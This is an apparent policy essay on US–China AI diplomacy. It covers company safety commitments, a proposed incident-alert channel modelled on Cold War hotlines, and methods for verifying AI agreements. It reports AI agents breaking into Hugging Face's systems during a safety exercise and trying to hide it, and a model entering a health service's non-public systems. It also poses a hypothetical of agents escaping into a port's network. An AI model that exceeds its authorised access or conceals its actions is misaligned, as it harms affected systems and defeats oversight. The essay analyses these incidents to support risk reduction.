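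The most durable product of Bletchley has been a scientific review of AI's risks rather than a declaration. The governments there backed the review, led by Yoshua Bengio, and a first version appeared in time for Seoul. Later versions have been published as the International AI Safety Report. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-linked think tank in Beijing, cited the report when it argued that managing AI's risks had become a global issue. Bengio's team has a chair, a staff and a publication to finish, and its work doesn't depend on agreement between Trump and Xi.

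### What companies did after Seoul

Companies made more specific promises in Seoul than governments did. Twenty have now signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese start-ups Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. Each promised to assess its models' risks, define the levels of risk it would consider intolerable and explain what it would do if a model reached them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the risk below those levels. The signatories were to publish their plans by the Paris summit in February 2025.

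*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had failed to publish a plan, including all three Chinese companies. So 12 of the other 17 had published one. If the eight failures were random, all three Chinese companies would be among them only about one time in 20.

The three Chinese start-ups may have missed the Seoul deadline because, like smaller companies elsewhere, they had fewer resources, rather than because they were Chinese. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies, most of them American, on separate promises they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%. The other ten averaged 41%, and none scored above 60%. The forum publishes technical guidance on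 keeping such commitments, which may have helped, but its members at the time were also some of the largest and richest developers, with staff to write safety documents.

Both studies rely largely on what companies make public, which is a limited guide to what they do. A company could publish an excellent plan and ignore it when a rival released a better model, or it could test carefully and publish little. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published tests even though it did not sign the commitments in Seoul. The commitment not to deploy matters most for safety, but outsiders would usually learn that a company had kept it only if the company announced that it had a model too dangerous to release.

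### The promises compared

| Promise | Precise? | Breach visible? | Named office? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Yes | Yes, at sea | Both navies | Survived Afghanistan and the end of the Soviet Union |
| Maritime safety, 1998 | Partly; the sides dispute rights near China | Yes | Both defence ministries | Stopped in 2022, resumed in 2024, survived a change of president |
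| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Partly; it depends on motive | Rarely | Ministers on both sides | Hacking fell, mostly beforehand; US officials alleged violations by 2018 |
| Phase One purchases, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Trade officials | China bought about 58% |
| Farm purchases, 2025–26 | Yes | Yes | Trade officials | Soybeans on track, other goods far behind |
| Second AI session, 2024 | No date | Yes | None announced | Did not happen under Biden |
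| Lima statement, 2024 | Partly | No | None | Neither side has withdrawn it |
| Company commitments, Seoul, 2024 | Partly; companies set their own limits | Missing plans yes, unsafe decisions rarely | Each company | 12 of 20 had published plans by late 2025 |

Phase One is the clearest reason not to trust the tests too much. It had exact figures, public data and officials in charge, yet China still fell more than 40% short of the purchase total. The exact figures made the shortfall obvious but gave China no reason to buy more. The 1972 agreement had the same advantages, but each navy also wanted the other to follow the rules and lost little by following them itself. That shared interest may explain better than any clause why the agreement has lasted so long.

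Eight cases are too few to show whether promises were kept because they were precise, because they were visible or because somebody was responsible for them. Even if each trait is simply present or absent, the three can combine in eight ways, so most combinations here have one example or none. The cases also differ in subject, and historians remember the 1972 agreement partly because it lasted. A fair sample would include the many small agreements between officials that nobody has written about.

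The maritime and AI talks in 2025 make the most useful comparison because they involved the same governments and presidents and took place during the same trade war. The maritime officers met in April and November, while the AI officials did not meet at all. The officers had a standing agreement, known counterparts and a list of recent encounters to review, whereas the AI officials would have had to start by deciding who should attend and why. This supports giving the AI dialogue permanent officials and a fixed schedule, but it is only one comparison. The officers also had 27 years of practice, and their countries' ships kept encountering each other whether or not the governments were talking.

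## What the AI incident channel would need in order to work

The incident channel is the most concrete AI agreement the United States and China reached in 2026, but each government's summit text gave it only one sentence. Bessent has said it is for serious incidents that could affect national security. A week after his November speech, it was still not public who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Nor was it public whether a government that receives an alert must reply. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention the channel, and by early December neither government had announced that it was open.

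It is also unclear which office in each capital would run the channel. China's commerce ministry promised to follow up on the September talks through the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). But the foreign ministry's arms control department, which handles nuclear weapons, also has formal responsibility for AI. The American government divides the subject among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. China's state planning agency and industry ministry also supported the earlier AI dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Trade officials can negotiate a channel, but they are an odd choice to answer it around the clock.

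### How an alert would travel

If AI agents being tested at an American company escaped and entered a Chinese port's computers, the company would have to notice before anyone could warn China. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, points out that some of this year's AI break-ins came to light only months later. The port's engineers may well notice first, and they would see an intrusion from America with no sign that it was an accident.

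The company then has to tell the American government, and its lawyers may prefer to wait. A report could bring lawsuits, an investigation and lost customers, and if the agents did no damage, perhaps nobody would find out without one. Federal rules mostly leave the choice to the company. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Those reports go to state officials, who don't handle talks with China.

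China has a stricter rule, in force since November 2025, that gives most network operators four hours to report a serious cyber incident. But it is aimed at the organisation whose network is harmed, so it may not cover a company whose agents broke into someone else's network. Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make major AI companies report serious incidents. ABC News reported that OpenAI called in September for secure channels to share threats, though it is easier for a company to support such a channel than to report its own failure.

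Once American officials know about the incident, they have to decide whether it is serious enough to pass on. Triolo expects a likely trigger to be AI agents gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The loose agents would meet Triolo's test as soon as they entered the port's computers, but Chan's only if the cranes stopped. Even if the incident met both tests, officials might stay silent because an alert would expose a weakness to a rival and they hoped the company would recover its agents by Monday.

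If the officials decide to warn China, they need a message to send. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, which one government could use to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. "Under investigation" is probably the most useful of these, because it lets officials send a warning before they understand what happened. A short form could give the time, the systems affected, whether the agents were still active and when to expect the next message. The Chinese government would also want to know how the agents got in, but American officials would be least willing to share that detail.

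The duty officer in Beijing has to be sure that the message is genuine, so it should arrive on dedicated encrypted equipment that a hacker or a loose AI agent could not easily imitate. Somebody then has to act on it. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has written that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States until the top leaders have decided on a response, which "may take days if not longer". If the leaders give permission in advance, the duty officer should be able to confirm receipt without waiting for that decision.

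Some alerts would have to reach the presidents at once. Melanie Sisson of Brookings included those about incidents affecting nuclear command systems. Al-Sayed notes that the 2022 US nuclear policy review suggests the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks with very grave consequences, possibly including cyberattacks.

### What silence would mean

A channel changes how officials interpret an intrusion even when no message arrives. To use invented numbers, suppose Chinese officials think the break-in at the port is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. They expect the American government to send an early warning after 80% of accidents, and a false one with only 5% of attacks, since giving notice would spoil most of them.

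If a warning arrives before the port notices anything, the chance that the break-in was an accident rises to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05), or 94%. If no warning arrives, it falls to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.95), or 17%. Without a channel, it would have stayed at 50%. So when both governments trust the channel, the lack of a warning becomes evidence of an attack, and an American company that waits a week to report an accident could make the accident look deliberate.

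A late warning is much weaker evidence of an accident than an early one, because once the port has complained, an attacker would also be tempted to claim it was an accident. If the American government would make that claim after 80% of accidents and 60% of attacks, its message raises the probability of an accident only from 50% to 57%.

### Lines that officials used, and one they didn't

The Moscow–Washington hotline opened in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, during which messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. The link used teletype rather than telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, which avoided hasty interpreting. Operators sent test messages every hour.

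American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the line to tell Alexei Kosygin that they were only going to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed the news to Egypt's president. An AI alert would similarly aim to explain an alarming event before the other government guesses at its meaning.

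The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987, handle more routine business. Duty staff in each capital exchange notices about missiles and inspections at any hour, mostly in fixed formats. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia had exchanged more than 25,000 notices by early 2023, or about six a day. Because they exchange notices so often, both staffs know the equipment works and somebody will answer.

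In 2013 the two governments also began to use the centres for cyber incidents. The Obama administration sent Russia a warning through them about election hacking in October 2016. The warning got through, but Russia denied responsibility and the dispute remained unsettled.

Al-Sayed thinks the centres are a useful model but a seriously limited one, because they carry notices about what governments themselves do, whereas private companies build the most advanced AI. She argues that copying them would be pointless unless governments also regulated those companies and held them responsible for failures. Her argument is strongest for accidents inside a laboratory, which officials may never hear about, and weaker for an intrusion the victim has already found, because the other government can then ask about it.

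The American and Chinese defence ministries set up a telephone line in 2008. Calls on it are between senior officials and usually arranged in advance, so each one is a small political event. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart and China refused. The Chinese defence ministry later said the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

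Freeman says Chinese officers had no authority to talk before their leaders settled on a position, but the ministry's statement suggests that the refusal was a protest. Instructions approved in advance would help if the officers lacked authority, but would do little if the refusal was deliberate.

American officers have had more success with calls that offer reassurance. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, called his Chinese counterpart to say the United States was not about to attack, according to Bob Woodward and Robert Costa's *Peril* (2021). A government has little reason to refuse a call that tells it something useful and asks for nothing. China may therefore readily accept American warnings but still ignore an American official who asks whether it was behind a break-in.

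The AI channel should probably resemble the centres more than the defence telephone line, with frequent written messages and staff who can confirm receipt without seeking approval. It would also need a link to the military's arrangements, because if AI agents entered a navy's network, two offices in each capital might send messages about it, and those messages would have to be consistent. Defence officials from both countries discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to The Korea Times.

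### The July 2026 break-in

VOA reported that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in July 2026 and tried to hide their activity. OpenAI was running the exercise, so it was in the best position to know whose agents they were. Hugging Face could have detected an intruder without knowing who had sent it. The American government depended largely on the companies to tell it, and the Chinese government had no official channel for learning about the break-in.

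In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The table applies four possible alert triggers to the July break-in and to the June one, treating the Australian service as if it were Chinese. The trigger about mistaken attacks comes from Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*.

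| Possible trigger | July: American platform | June: if the service had been Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access in either country (Triolo) | Yes | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Not on the public evidence | No |
| Could affect national security (Bessent) | Arguable | Arguable |
| China could mistake it for an attack | Unlikely | Yes |

The United States probably did not need to send China an urgent alert in July if OpenAI could establish that the agents had not reached Chinese systems. If OpenAI could not say where they had gone, an early notice marked "under investigation" would have been sensible. A routine notice would still have been worthwhile once the agents were under control, because Chinese developers publish models on Hugging Face and Chinese laboratories may run similar tests.

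If the June case had happened in China, it would have been more urgent, even though it caused no serious harm. Chinese security staff would have found an American company's AI inside a government health service, and they might reasonably have suspected espionage. A threshold based only on damage would miss such a case. Since the channel's main purpose is to prevent misunderstanding, the better test is whether the other government could mistake the incident for a deliberate act.

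### Why human control is harder to check

An alert leaves a record on both sides. If China suffers a break-in and later learns that the United States knew about it and kept quiet, it will know that the United States failed to warn it. The Shenzhen understanding, which by Bessent's account says that humans should be involved in military decisions, can't be checked this way, because an outsider can't tell an officer who weighs each decision from one who approves whatever is put in front of them.

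Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis and worsen the ordinary blind spots in human judgment. A president could then make the final decision without really controlling it. Jiang wants the two governments to define "meaningful human control" together, so they can't use the same phrase for different amounts of machine autonomy.

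Even with a shared definition, approval records would prove little. An officer who accepts all 100 recommendations may have received 100 good ones. A better test is to plant bad recommendations in a drill and count how many the officer rejects. Each military could do this alone, but neither would want the other to watch, and the results might not hold in a war. Sisson has proposed a narrower rule, that only humans may start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. That is easier to define, though after an attack each government would still have to take the other's word about whether a human started it.

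### Proposals for verifying AI agreements

Researchers have made more progress on checking how countries train large models, because training takes thousands of specialised chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, assesses ten ways to detect secret data centres or forbidden training. Some, such as satellite images and energy monitoring, work from a distance. Others, such as inspections and chips that report their location, need cooperation.

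Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a way to check what AI chips have been used for. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model it is training. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run, and inspectors repeat small parts of it to see whether the fingerprints match. They need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a forbidden run used 5% of the chips in a data centre and the inspectors picked 60 at random, they would have about a 95% chance of including at least one from that run (1 − 0.95^60). The method can't catch a run on chips that the inspectors don't know about, so they also need a reliable record of who owns which chips.

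Mauricio Baker and colleagues suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that governments combine security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and information from staff, including whistleblowers. A government that cheated would have to defeat several largely independent checks. But nobody had yet built or thoroughly tested much of this technology, and each government would worry that the other's equipment was for spying.

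These methods could support a limit on training or a rule that developers test models before release. They would reveal little about how an officer uses a finished model, which may need far fewer chips than training does. The incident channel can start without them, so it is a more practical first project than a limit on AI development.

### What the first year would have to show

The governments would first have to name the offices, staff them day and night, and agree on a threshold and a form for alerts. They could then practise on cases that are already public by writing the alerts they would have wanted in June and July. Experts told VOA that even exchanging information about recent incidents and safety practices would be a good start. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thought September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship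 allows.

Weekly tests at unannounced times would show whether anyone answers. If all 52 tests in a year succeeded, the true failure rate would probably be below 6%, at least in calm conditions. The refused call of 2023 came during a quarrel, so tests in the days after a new chip restriction or an arms sale to Taiwan would be more informative than tests in calm periods.

A year without alerts would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that there were no serious incidents or that nobody reported them. The governments could make this easier to judge by publishing the number of alerts without their contents. If journalists had found six incidents above the agreed threshold and the official count was one, the reporting rules would need fixing. The most convincing evidence that the channel works would be one government warning the other about an accident it could have hidden, and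 getting a reply within minutes, during a dispute about something else.
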